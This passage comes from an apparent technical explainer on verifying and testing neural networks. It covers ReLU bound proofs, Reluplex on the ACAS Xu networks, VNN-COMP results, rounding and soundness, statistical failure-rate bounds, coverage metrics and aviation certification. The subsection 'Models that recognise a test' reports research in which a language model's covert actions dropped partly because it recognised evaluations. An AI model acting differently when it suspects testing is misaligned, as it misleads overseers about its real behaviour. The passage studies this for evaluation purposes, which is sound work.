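| Case | Inputs | Formula for y | Range of y | Is y always above 0.5? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h2 off | 0.6 to 1 | x | 0.6 to 1 | Yes |
| h2 on | 1 to 1.4 | 2 − x | 0.6 to 1 | Yes |

The two cases together prove that the network is right on the whole range.

Whether a split is necessary depends on how the verifier calculates its bounds. The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest value of each neuron separately. Before the split, h1 is at least 0.6 and h2 is at most 0.4, so y is at least 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.2, which is too weak a bound to prove the property. The bound is too pessimistic because it combines the value of h1 at x = 0.6 with the value of h2 at x = 1.4.

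A better way is to bound each neuron by a straight line. On this range, h2 is at most 0.5(x − 0.6), the line that joins its values at the two ends. So y is at least x − 2 × 0.5(x − 0.6) = 0.6, which proves the property without a split. The best current verifiers combine such bounds with branch-and-bound. In larger networks the bounds get looser from layer to layer, so some splitting is usually still necessary.

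No known method is fast on every network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that this kind of verification is NP-complete by building networks that compute logical formulas. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)) is 1 when at least one is 1 and 0 otherwise, so a single ReLU can compute "a or b or c". A network can add up n such clauses, and its output reaches n only if all n are true at once. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach n would therefore solve the logic problem 3-SAT, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

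### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known early proofs concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored the right advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 GB, and that size was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 prototype networks that together take up less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side, and the option with the lowest score becomes the advice.

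Katz and colleagues built Reluplex by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities. Reluplex gives each ReLU one variable for its total and another for its output, and allows the two to be inconsistent at first, so a ReLU might temporarily have a total of 0 and an output of 0.5. The program corrects these inconsistencies one by one and splits a neuron only after correcting it five times. Splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle whether each of the others was on or off.

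The table shows seven of the ten properties they checked.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved on 41, ran out of time on 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved on 1, failed on 35 | 23 hours |
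| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved on all | 11 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time | Not reported |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed | 11 hours |

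They proved the other three, each on a single network, in 6 to 50 hours.

Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per network for the first property. Hanin and Rolnick's estimate gives around 20 billion linear regions for a network with 300 neurons and five inputs. The property concerns only some of these regions, but the difference still suggests that most splits dealt with very many regions at once.

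Katz and colleagues also checked whether the network's advice could change when each input value moved by at most a small amount. Larger input sets took longer to check. Around one input point, the proof took 6 seconds for a maximum change of 0.01 and four hours for 0.1.

### What verifiers can prove now

The ACAS Xu networks are now easy to verify. They are still used in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The competition has 186 ACAS Xu problems, each pairing a network with a property, and allows 116 seconds for each. Three verifiers solved all of them; they proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in 47. One of the three, PyRAT, took between one and three seconds on each of the first 45. Faster hardware accounts for part of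 the improvement since 2017.

The main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Nearly a third of the problems involve tiny sentence classifiers, and α,β-CROWN solved 91% of the rest. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Problems | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
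| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| VGG-16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Power grid predictions | 4,000 to 680,000 | 69 | 99% |
| Photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 89% |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 62% |

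Most of the photograph problems are about robustness to small changes in an image. Other benchmarks check that a prediction error stays within a limit, that a larger input never lowers the output, or that a controller keeps a system stable.

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are far smaller than VGG-16 but much harder to verify, probably because attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, which makes linear bounds loose. Some of the VGG-16 problems also allow only a single pixel to change. For the traffic sign networks, whose weights are mostly restricted to 1 and −1, the verifiers found counterexamples but proved no properties.

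Even a network with 138 million parameters is less than one seven-thousandth the size of a language model with a trillion parameters. The main track's only text benchmark uses a language model to turn sentences into lists of numbers, and the verifiers check only the small classifier that takes those lists as input.

These percentages don't measure how often a verifier would solve a typical problem, because people choose the benchmarks partly for their difficulty. One set of 60 problems, of which α,β-CROWN solved 63%, includes 18 that it had already failed to solve within 1,000 seconds. They came from a pool of 60,000 robustness problems, and α,β-CROWN had run out of time on only 5% of those.

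The networks in that pool were specially trained to make proofs easier. One of them labels 84% of small test photographs correctly. For 66% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN can prove that the label stays correct under any change of up to 2 in each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255. The corresponding network for changes of up to 8 labels only 57% correctly, and the proofs cover 35%.

### When a proof is wrong

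A verifier is sound if every property it claims to have proved really holds, and complete if it can prove every property that holds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains why soundness is hard to achieve for networks in practice. Proofs often assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the result can depend on the order of operations. In the usual 64-bit format, 10^16 + 1 − 10^16 gives 0, while 10^16 − 10^16 + 1 gives 1. Two computers that add a neuron's inputs in different orders can therefore get slightly different totals. In the two-neuron network, an x just below 1.5 belongs to class A by exact arithmetic, but a small rounding error could lower y to 0.5 and change the answer.

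Verifiers round their own calculations too. Katz and colleagues let their verifier, Reluplex, round because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. They had it rebuild its equations whenever the accumulated error exceeded one millionth, but acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee soundness. A verifier can allow for rounding by widening its bounds slightly. PyRAT's developers say their tool is sound for rounded arithmetic on an ordinary processor, but don't claim this for graphics processors.

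In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 verifiers gave 1,135 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate gave 955 of these and α,β-CROWN gave one. Agate's developer attributes its total largely to a bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues don't count how many errors were due to rounding. Under their rules, a counterexample earns full points even if it violates the property only when an error of 0.0001 in the output is allowed, but such a counterexample doesn't count against a verifier that claimed a proof. Some disagreements very close to a decision boundary therefore remain unresolved.

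A false proof is harder to detect than a false counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. A verifier called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The people who built this benchmark had removed most images with adversarial examples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on two other benchmarks, so its 200 claimed proofs need confirmation.

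To catch such errors, the competition includes networks with hidden counterexamples and networks built from logical formulas with known answers. In the long run, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. This would be particularly useful for tools like Vibecheck, which came second in 2026 and which its developers created with an AI coding assistant in two months. (It had no incorrect answers in the main track.)

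Another approach is to verify the code that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight general-purpose program verifiers on 912 problems. The most successful, CBMC, solved 375 correctly in its best configuration but gave false alarms on 69 others. ESBMC made no mistakes in its best configuration but solved only 162 and ran out of time or memory on the rest.

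### Small neighbourhoods

A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 colour values. If each can rise or fall by up to two whole steps, there are about 10^2,147 versions of the photograph, far more than any test suite could check, and a single robustness proof covers them all. But those versions make up only about one in 10^5,251 of all possible images of that size, and they look practically the same to a person. A proof for one photograph of a lorry doesn't cover a second photograph of the same lorry taken from a few steps away.

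One competition benchmark does deal with camera movement, but its examples are shifts of a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of 0.00025 degrees.

Proofs can cover much larger regions when a network has few inputs. In the cersyve benchmark, the property must hold for every state of a simple control system within fixed limits, and two to six numbers describe each state. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 problems, proving the property in six and finding counterexamples in the other six. According to the proposal for cersyve, most other benchmarks cover only small neighbourhoods of chosen inputs or part of the possible states.

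### The specification problem

Nobody can write down most of what people want from a neural network as a property to prove. A robustness property avoids this problem by requiring near-copies of a labelled image to keep its label. If that label is wrong, a network proven to have the property is wrong on every near-copy.

Some benchmarks use a second network to describe more meaningful changes. In one, a trained generator produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier checks that the classifier labels them all correctly. The proof covers only the images the generator can produce, which may not match the way people write. The sentence benchmark has a similar weakness because its input set is the smallest box containing the numbers that represent a sentence and some automatically generated variants. The box may leave out other paraphrases and include points that don't correspond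 to any sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may not be real sentences.

The property being checked can also be wrong, as the second ACAS Xu property was. It failed on 35 networks whose behaviour turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the other aircraft is far away.

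Supporters of verification can reply that a partial specification is still useful if it excludes a dangerous output. The two ACAS Xu properties about an aircraft directly ahead rule out "clear of conflict" but don't define the best advice. The proofs cover every combination of distance, angle and speed in a given range, whereas the 1.5 million simulated encounters used in earlier certification work would leave gaps. This is a stronger result than robustness around a few chosen inputs.

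However, a network that always advised "strong right" would satisfy both properties, so developers still need to test how good the advice is. The proofs also concern one piece of advice at a time. Katz and colleagues did not prove that an aircraft following the advice would avoid a collision, which they left to future work.

The reply also works only if the dangerous situation can be described in terms of the network's inputs. "Directly ahead" is easy to write as a range of angles, but there is no such description of "a pedestrian is in the road" in pixels or of "a request for help with a crime" in tokens.

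## What a sample of tests says about untested inputs

If testers draw inputs at random from those a system will receive in use, and can tell whether each output is right, they can put an upper limit on how often the system fails on untested inputs, but they don't learn which of those inputs it fails on. Unlike a proof, this method doesn't require a formula that describes the inputs.

### The bound after n tests without a failure

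If a system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it receives in use, a test drawn at random from those inputs passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. With a failure rate of 1%, 100 tests all pass about 37% of the time, and 300 tests all pass about 5% of the time.

After n passes, testers can therefore reject any failure rate that would have made this result unlikely. The usual cut-off is 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives the highest failure rate they can't reject:

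p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, all passing | Time at one test per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 8 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years |

The formula doesn't include the number of possible inputs. About 30,000 passing tests therefore support the same claim for a program with a million possible inputs as for a language model with 10^450 possible prompts, an advantage that no coverage measure has.

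The 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate is above the bound, a sample of this size exposes at least one failure at least 95% of the time. The probability that this particular system's failure rate is below the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on what we believed before testing. A single failure among the n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so supporting a claim of 1 in 10,000 then takes about 47,000 tests. Even that rate may be too high, since a service that answers ten million requests a day could produce 1,000 wrong answers a day.

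### Very high reliability

Regulators have long asked that critical aircraft systems have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this demand is reasonable, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

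Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how long it would take to test for this kind of reliability. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would run for ten billion hours on average before failing, so testing one copy until its first failure would take over a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. By the bound above, demonstrating this reliability without any failures would take three times as long.

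They also examine two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each fault as it appears, record how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of debugging. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

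The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two of them fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Measuring how often very reliable versions fail together would take as long as testing the whole system. If joint failures occurred once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none.

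Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that receives inputs rarely but runs quickly. A system that handles one input a day in use and takes a tenth of a second per test could reach the same target in about 1.3 years. A flight-control system handles ten or more inputs per second, so it can't benefit from this.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, which starts from a prior (a probability distribution over failure rates that represents belief before testing) and updates it. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge, they derive the probability that a program which has run for T hours without failure will run for another t hours:

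T ÷ (T + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. We would need to have already seen a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of a billion more.

Knowing that the developers used a good method doesn't help much either. If a method has succeeded on all of n previous projects, a similar calculation gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it succeeds on the next one. After ten successes in ten projects, the next still has a 1 in 12 chance of failure, even if it is just like the earlier ones.

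Computers have since become much faster. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that simulation now makes very long test runs feasible, but say that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulator and the oracle can be trusted. They also object to readers who credit them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. They think the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence testers can collect.

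### What prior knowledge adds

A Bayesian assessor with a strong enough prior needs fewer tests but has to justify that prior. Zhao, Robu and colleagues warn in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) that the conclusion depends heavily on the prior when tests show few or no failures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes an alternative called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable answer.

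For example, suppose engineers are 90% confident that a system fails on at most 1 in 10,000 inputs, and want to be 95% confident that it fails on at most 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 1 in 10,000. It puts the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where an unacceptable system has the best chance of passing. After n passes, confidence is at least

0.9 × 0.9999^n ÷ (0.9 × 0.9999^n + 0.1 × 0.999^n)

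This reaches 95% after 830 tests, while the bound without a prior requires about 3,000. The reduction comes entirely from the engineers' initial 90%, so it is only as well justified as their reasons for that figure.

This calculation still assumes that the tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) finds that this assumption can make the results "extremely optimistic". A related paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), allows for dependence by adding one unknown, the probability that a failure follows another failure.

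In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) ask how confident an assessor can be that a classifier's failure rate is at most 1 in 100, when the target is 1 in 10,000. Confidence rises with every passed test if the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, but with any doubt about independence, it rises for a while, then falls and eventually approaches zero as more tests pass.

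A very long run of passes can suggest that failures are clustered rather than independent. A system that fails independently on 1 in 10,000 inputs has less than one chance in 20,000 of passing 100,000 tests in a row. But if all of a system's failures occur in rare, long stretches of bad conditions, it could easily pass every test, even if it fails on 2% of inputs overall. Under the least favourable prior, clustered failures eventually become the more likely explanation as the run of passes grows.

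### What can go wrong with a learned system

The bound applies only if testers sample from the operational profile, the probability distribution of inputs in use. But this distribution can change. Suppose a driving system fails on 2% of snowy images and no other images, and snow appears in one test image in 1,000. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 50,000, and the system has a 55% chance of passing all 30,000 tests. If snow makes up 20% of images in winter, the failure rate rises to 1 in 250, which is 40 times the bound the testers calculated.

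The effect of switching to a different dataset is hard to predict. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, trained three networks to steer a car and tested them on images from a separately collected dataset. One network's average steering error rose from 0.010 on validation images to 0.096 on the new images, while another's fell from 0.061 to 0.050.

An adversary searches for failures instead of sampling from the operational profile, so a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 offers little protection. One of the digit networks that Yan and colleagues retrained classified 98.7% of ordinary images correctly but none of the images made by a standard attack. Even an attacker who tries 10,000 random inputs has a 63% chance of finding at least one failure at that rate, and can then use it repeatedly.

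Test inputs taken from recordings are often not independent. A camera that takes 30 frames per second produces 30,000 images in under 17 minutes, but they may all show the same road in the same weather. Treating them as 30,000 independent tests would greatly overstate the evidence.

The bound also covers only failures that the oracle detects. If the oracle misses half of them at random, the bound doubles to 6/n. If the oracle always misses a particular kind, the tests provide no bound for that kind. People who label images can easily make more than one mistake in 10,000, so when failures are that rare, many apparent failures may be labelling errors, and some real failures may go unnoticed.

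When a system acts, whether it acted correctly may depend on what would have happened if it had acted differently. Salako and Muhammad discuss a safety monitor that can make a car brake. If the car brakes and nobody is hurt, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Someone has to work out what would have happened without the braking, usually with a simulation that may be wrong.

Salako and Muhammad also find that recording too little about each failure can make a cautious assessment too optimistic. The monitor can fail in two ways, by braking unnecessarily or by not braking when it should. In an example with two failures, confidence calculated from the total number of failures grew as the monitor passed more tests. When they took the type of failure into account under the same weak assumptions, confidence stayed at zero. It grew only if the assessor also had evidence that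 neither type could be rarer than some practical minimum.

The bound applies only to the tested version. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a small fix to an ordinary program can introduce a new fault. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so without further evidence testers have to start again. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the periods between significant updates or changes in environment, and cite methods that carry over some evidence from before a change.

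Test results can also mislead when developers choose between versions. If they test 20 unacceptable versions on separate samples, and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Someone who sees only the passing version's result would wrongly conclude that it is acceptable.

### Models that recognise a test

Language models can detect signs that a prompt comes from a test, such as an artificial scenario or an unusually easy opportunity to cheat. If a model behaves differently when it detects these signs, it can fail more often in use than in testing, even on the same topics and tasks.

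Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, studied this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be under evaluation, and experiments on this reasoning gave evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

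If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests, only the other 10% provide evidence about its behaviour in use. Then 30,000 passes count as 3,000, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, the passes set no bound. Testers can use the model's written reasoning to get some idea of how many tests it recognises, but it may also respond to signs of a test that it doesn't mention.

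### Covering the input space

Sampling can miss rare kinds of input, so some researchers measure whether a test suite includes each kind. The simplest approach is to describe inputs by a few features and count the combinations that the tests include, as with covering arrays. For example, if testers describe driving images by weather (clear, rain or snow), time (day or night) and road (city or motorway), there are 16 pairs of values from different features, and six well-chosen images can include them all.

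Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), whose co-authors include Kuhn and Kacker of NIST, use such combinations to compare two datasets in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*. They calculate the share of combinations in one dataset that are missing from the other:

coverage difference = combinations in the new data but not in the old ÷ all combinations in the new data

Suppose the old data include every pair of values that doesn't involve snow. The new data contain a clear day in the city and a snowy night on a motorway, which makes six pairs. Two of these, snow with night and snow with motorway, are missing from the old data, so the difference is 33%. Lanus and colleagues illustrate the measure by applying it to predicting how well a network trained on one dataset will do on another. This is more relevant to failures than a simple count of combinations, but an illustration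 can't establish how reliable the predictions are. The measure also can't detect a difference in a feature that nobody listed.

Byun and colleagues avoid writing the list by hand. They train a second network, a variational autoencoder, to compress each image into a few numbers and rebuild the image from them. The possible values of these numbers form a latent space. They divide the range of each number into k sections, so that each section contains an equal share of the training images. With d numbers, this gives k^d cells:

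latent-space coverage = cells that contain at least one test ÷ k^d

In an example that used two numbers, each divided into ten sections, 45 images of digits reached 34 of the 100 cells. Byun and colleagues had deliberately left 2s and 6s out of the images, and some of the empty cells corresponded to those digits. The autoencoder can turn a point in an empty cell into an image, which shows testers what kind of input is missing.

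In their main experiment, they divided each of seven numbers into five or six sections, which gives 78,125 or 279,936 cells. They went through a large pool of images in random order and kept those that reached a new cell. They selected up to 10,000 images, so they could cover at most 13% or 4% of the cells. The table shows the share of selected tests that revealed a failure, with the range across three networks for each task. The last column shows this share for a method that doesn't use coverage and picks the inputs on which the network is least certain.

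| Task | Random selection | Latent-space coverage | Least certain first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 11.0 to 11.5% | 7.1 to 7.7% | 31.0 to 41.0% |
| Small photographs | About 11% | 11.2 to 11.7% | 24.5 to 43.3% |
| Steering a car | 16.0 to 17.4% | 30.9 to 65.0% | 55.7 to 78.3% |

(One of the random results for photographs is printed as 1.1%, presumably a misprint for 11%. The published scores also seem to treat suites that stopped growing early as if they had reached full size, which may explain the low figures for digits.)

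Latent-space coverage clearly helped only with steering, where the test images came from different conditions from the training images. Byun and colleagues suggest that measures which reward novelty do well in this situation. But picking uncertain inputs found more failures for all nine networks, and adding any coverage measure to that method generally made it worse. Kim and colleagues report that Input Domain Coverage, another measure based on combinations in a latent space, correlates strongly with fault detection. The evidence for this kind of coverage is mixed, though better than for most neuron-based measures.

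Developers of self-driving cars test them on scenarios, such as another car cutting in on a wet motorway. A scenario describes a sequence of events, so it can capture a dangerous situation that no single image shows. However, passing every scenario on a list doesn't by itself show how much risk remains, and without a sound way to estimate that risk, the number of scenarios passed is weak evidence about failures. Salako and Muhammad cite a 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues that calls for firmer statistical grounds for estimating the remaining risk and deciding when to stop scenario testing.

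### Combining coverage with a bound

Coverage of features shows whether testers have left a kind of input untested, and the bound shows how often the system could be failing. A test set can do well on one and poorly on the other. The six images cover all pairs of weather, time and road, but even if testers had drawn them at random, six passes would only rule out failure rates above 39%. Conversely, 30,000 random images have a 74% chance of missing a situation that occurs once in 100,000 images.

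Testers also cannot calculate a failure rate directly from tests they chose for other reasons. The least-certain-first method produced failures on up to 78% of its tests, but the network it tested would fail much less often on ordinary inputs.

Testers can combine the two approaches by dividing inputs into categories and drawing random tests within each one. Suppose that category i makes up a share w_i of inputs in use, and the system passes n_i tests in that category. If it passes every test in every category, the overall failure rate at 95% confidence is at most about

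3 × the largest value of w_i/n_i

The following table compares two ways to divide 30,000 tests when 1% of images contain snow.

| Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | 29,700 clear, 300 snowy | 15,000 of each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In clear weather | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| In snow | 1% | 0.02% |
| Overall, with 1% snow | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Overall, with 20% snow | 0.2% | 0.016% |

Testing in proportion to use gives the lower overall bound in the first year, but splitting the tests evenly is much safer if the weather may change. When the share of snow changes, testers can put the new share into the formula without running new tests. The method still requires the snowy test images to resemble the snow that the car will encounter, and it provides no separate bound for smoke or flooding unless testers made them categories.

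## How safety standards use coverage for code and for learned systems

Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, aviation authorities accept coverage as evidence about ordinary software only when the tests come from written requirements. Developers first write down what the software must do. Testers then write tests from those requirements instead of from the code, and measure which code the tests ran. According to *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015), the goal of measuring coverage is to show that the tests are adequate or to find out how to improve them.

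How much coverage DO-178C requires depends on the harm a failure could do.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Coverage required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous, such as a few serious or fatal injuries | Statement and decision |
| C | Major, such as a significant loss of safety margin | Statement |
| D | Minor, such as slightly more work for the crew | None |
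| E | No effect on safety | None |

(MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition changes its decision's outcome by itself.)

ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, uses the same three measures. Its levels run the opposite way, from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. The 2018 edition highly recommends statement coverage at levels A and B, branch coverage at B, C and D, and MC/DC at D, and recommends each measure less strongly at the other levels. It sets no required percentage, so a developer with low coverage can add tests or justify the gap by other means.

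### What a gap in coverage reveals

Suppose a program is required to sound an alarm if an aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up. The programmer writes this function.

```
function gear_alarm(altitude, wheels_down, test_mode)
    if altitude < 500 and not wheels_down:
        return ALARM
    if test_mode:
        return ALARM
    return SILENT
```

A tester who works from the requirement tries 300 feet with the wheels up, 300 feet with the wheels down, and 800 feet with the wheels up, all with test mode off. All three tests pass and satisfy MC/DC for the first decision, but none runs the second "return ALARM". NASA's software engineering handbook lists four possible explanations for a gap like this.

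| Explanation | In this example | Usual remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing test | Another requirement lets mechanics trigger the alarm, but nobody tested it | Write the test |
| Missing requirement | Mechanics need the feature, but nobody wrote it down | Add the requirement and test it |
| Extraneous or dead code | A programmer added the lines while debugging and forgot them | Remove them |
| Deactivated code | Only another model of aircraft uses the feature | Show that nothing can switch it on in this one |

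The tester could close the gap by turning test mode on and recording ALARM as the expected output, but that test would only confirm the code's current behaviour and might hide a feature that nobody wanted. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski says his company measures coverage by rerunning the same requirements-based tests it uses to check functions. If no test can reach a piece of code, NASA's *SWE-190* allows engineers to analyse or inspect the code instead.

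### The argument for coverage

The standards don't set out their reasoning as a formal argument, but it is roughly this:

1. Written requirements describe what the software should do, and every piece of code traces to a requirement.
2. Tests written from the requirements check each one, and the software passes.
3. Coverage shows which code these tests did not run.
4. Each gap has one of a few explanations, and engineers agree on what to do about each.
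5. Unintended behaviour mostly comes from code that no requirement asked for, so closing the gaps removes most of it.

Conclusion: when the software passes its requirements-based tests and engineers have resolved every gap in coverage, they have tested enough to stop.

Romanski describes coverage as an agreed point at which to stop testing, which would otherwise continue beyond any reasonable limit. Premise 5 is the weakest, even for ordinary code. For example, the function that divided by zero when a and b were both true had no extra code, and two tests covered every line and branch without exposing the fault. DO-178C partly compensates for this weakness by requiring reviews of the requirements, design and code, and tests with abnormal inputs.

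### The same argument for a neural network

Premise 1 fails because nobody can trace a requirement to a single neuron. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that people can't interpret the weights of a deep network, and that its intended behaviour comes implicitly from training rather than written requirements. Requirements can still apply to the whole network, as do the properties that Katz and colleagues proved for the ACAS Xu networks.

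Testers can still write tests from such requirements (premise 2), but passing those tests establishes less. Suppose a network must find at least 99% of runways in images. Testing it on a sample of images can support the claim that it does, but a network that meets the requirement can still miss a particular runway every time.

Bezzecchi and colleagues also reject premise 3. They write that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can give 100% coverage. This is true of the code that calculates the neurons, but a ReLU neuron can output zero on every test, so neuron coverage with a threshold can stay below 100%.

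No agreed remedy exists for those gaps (premise 4). For example, the earlier two-neuron network computes y = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) and puts x in class A when y is above 0.5. If the only tests are −1 and 0.75, the second neuron is off in both and looks like dead code. Removing it would leave y = max(0, x), which puts every x above 0.5 in class A. The removal repairs the network if that is the intended rule, but breaks it if only values between 0.5 and 1.5 belong in class A.

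A tester can tell which of these is true only from the requirement, and a tester who had the requirement could already have tested x = 2. The gap is still a useful hint here because the weights show that the missing tests are those with x above 1, but the weights of a neuron deep inside an image network don't show which tests are missing.

Premise 5 fails most clearly for neural networks. In the alarm function, separate lines of code produce the unexplained behaviour, so measuring coverage can identify them. In a network, the same neurons produce right answers on some inputs and wrong answers on others. The three earlier tests of the two-neuron network covered every path and still missed its fault.

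A high neuron coverage figure doesn't support the conclusion that testing of a neural network is complete. High code coverage does still support that conclusion for the ordinary software that loads and runs the network.

### What EASA expects instead

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in March 2024, as Issue 02 of its concept paper. EASA expects developers to follow the existing rules for airborne software when building the software that runs a trained network. For the network itself, it replaces code coverage with coverage of the requirements and operating conditions.

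Developers list parameters such as altitude, brightness and camera blur, with a range for each. These define the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the network is supposed to work. Before developers treat verification as complete, EASA expects them to confirm that:

- their verification covers every requirement;
- their evaluation of performance covers all pairs of ODD parameters;
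- their checks for stability under small disturbances, such as sensor noise, cover the whole ODD;
- their test data cover the whole ODD and are sufficiently complete and representative.

EASA calls this step "verification of verification" and says it supports confidence that there is no unintended behaviour, which is the purpose of structural coverage in premise 5. It adds that developers' explanations of how the model works also help.

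Covering all pairs is the same idea as a two-way covering array. Ten parameters divided into five ranges each give 45 pairs of parameters and 1,125 pairs of ranges. Covering those pairs of ranges takes at least 25 tests, compared with almost 10 million to cover every combination. If the developer divides each parameter into ten ranges, there are 4,500 pairs, which take at least 100 tests. The objective doesn't specify how finely to divide the parameters, so a figure for ODD coverage depends on the developer's choices, much as neuron coverage depends on a threshold. Testing all pairs can also miss failures that need three or more conditions. Every system in the NIST data had such failures.

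Developers can interpret a gap in operational design domain (ODD) coverage, unlike a gap in neuron coverage. If no test combines low sun with a blurred camera, the developer knows which images to collect, and a person can usually mark the runway in them. Demonstrating compliance with the objectives is still difficult. *Verifiable ODD Coverage in AI-Based Systems* (2026) describes this as a new engineering challenge and proposes a method.

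EASA also expects developers to limit how much worse the network could do on new inputs than on its training data. One formula in the guidance puts the limit on this gap at

√((d × log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) ÷ n)

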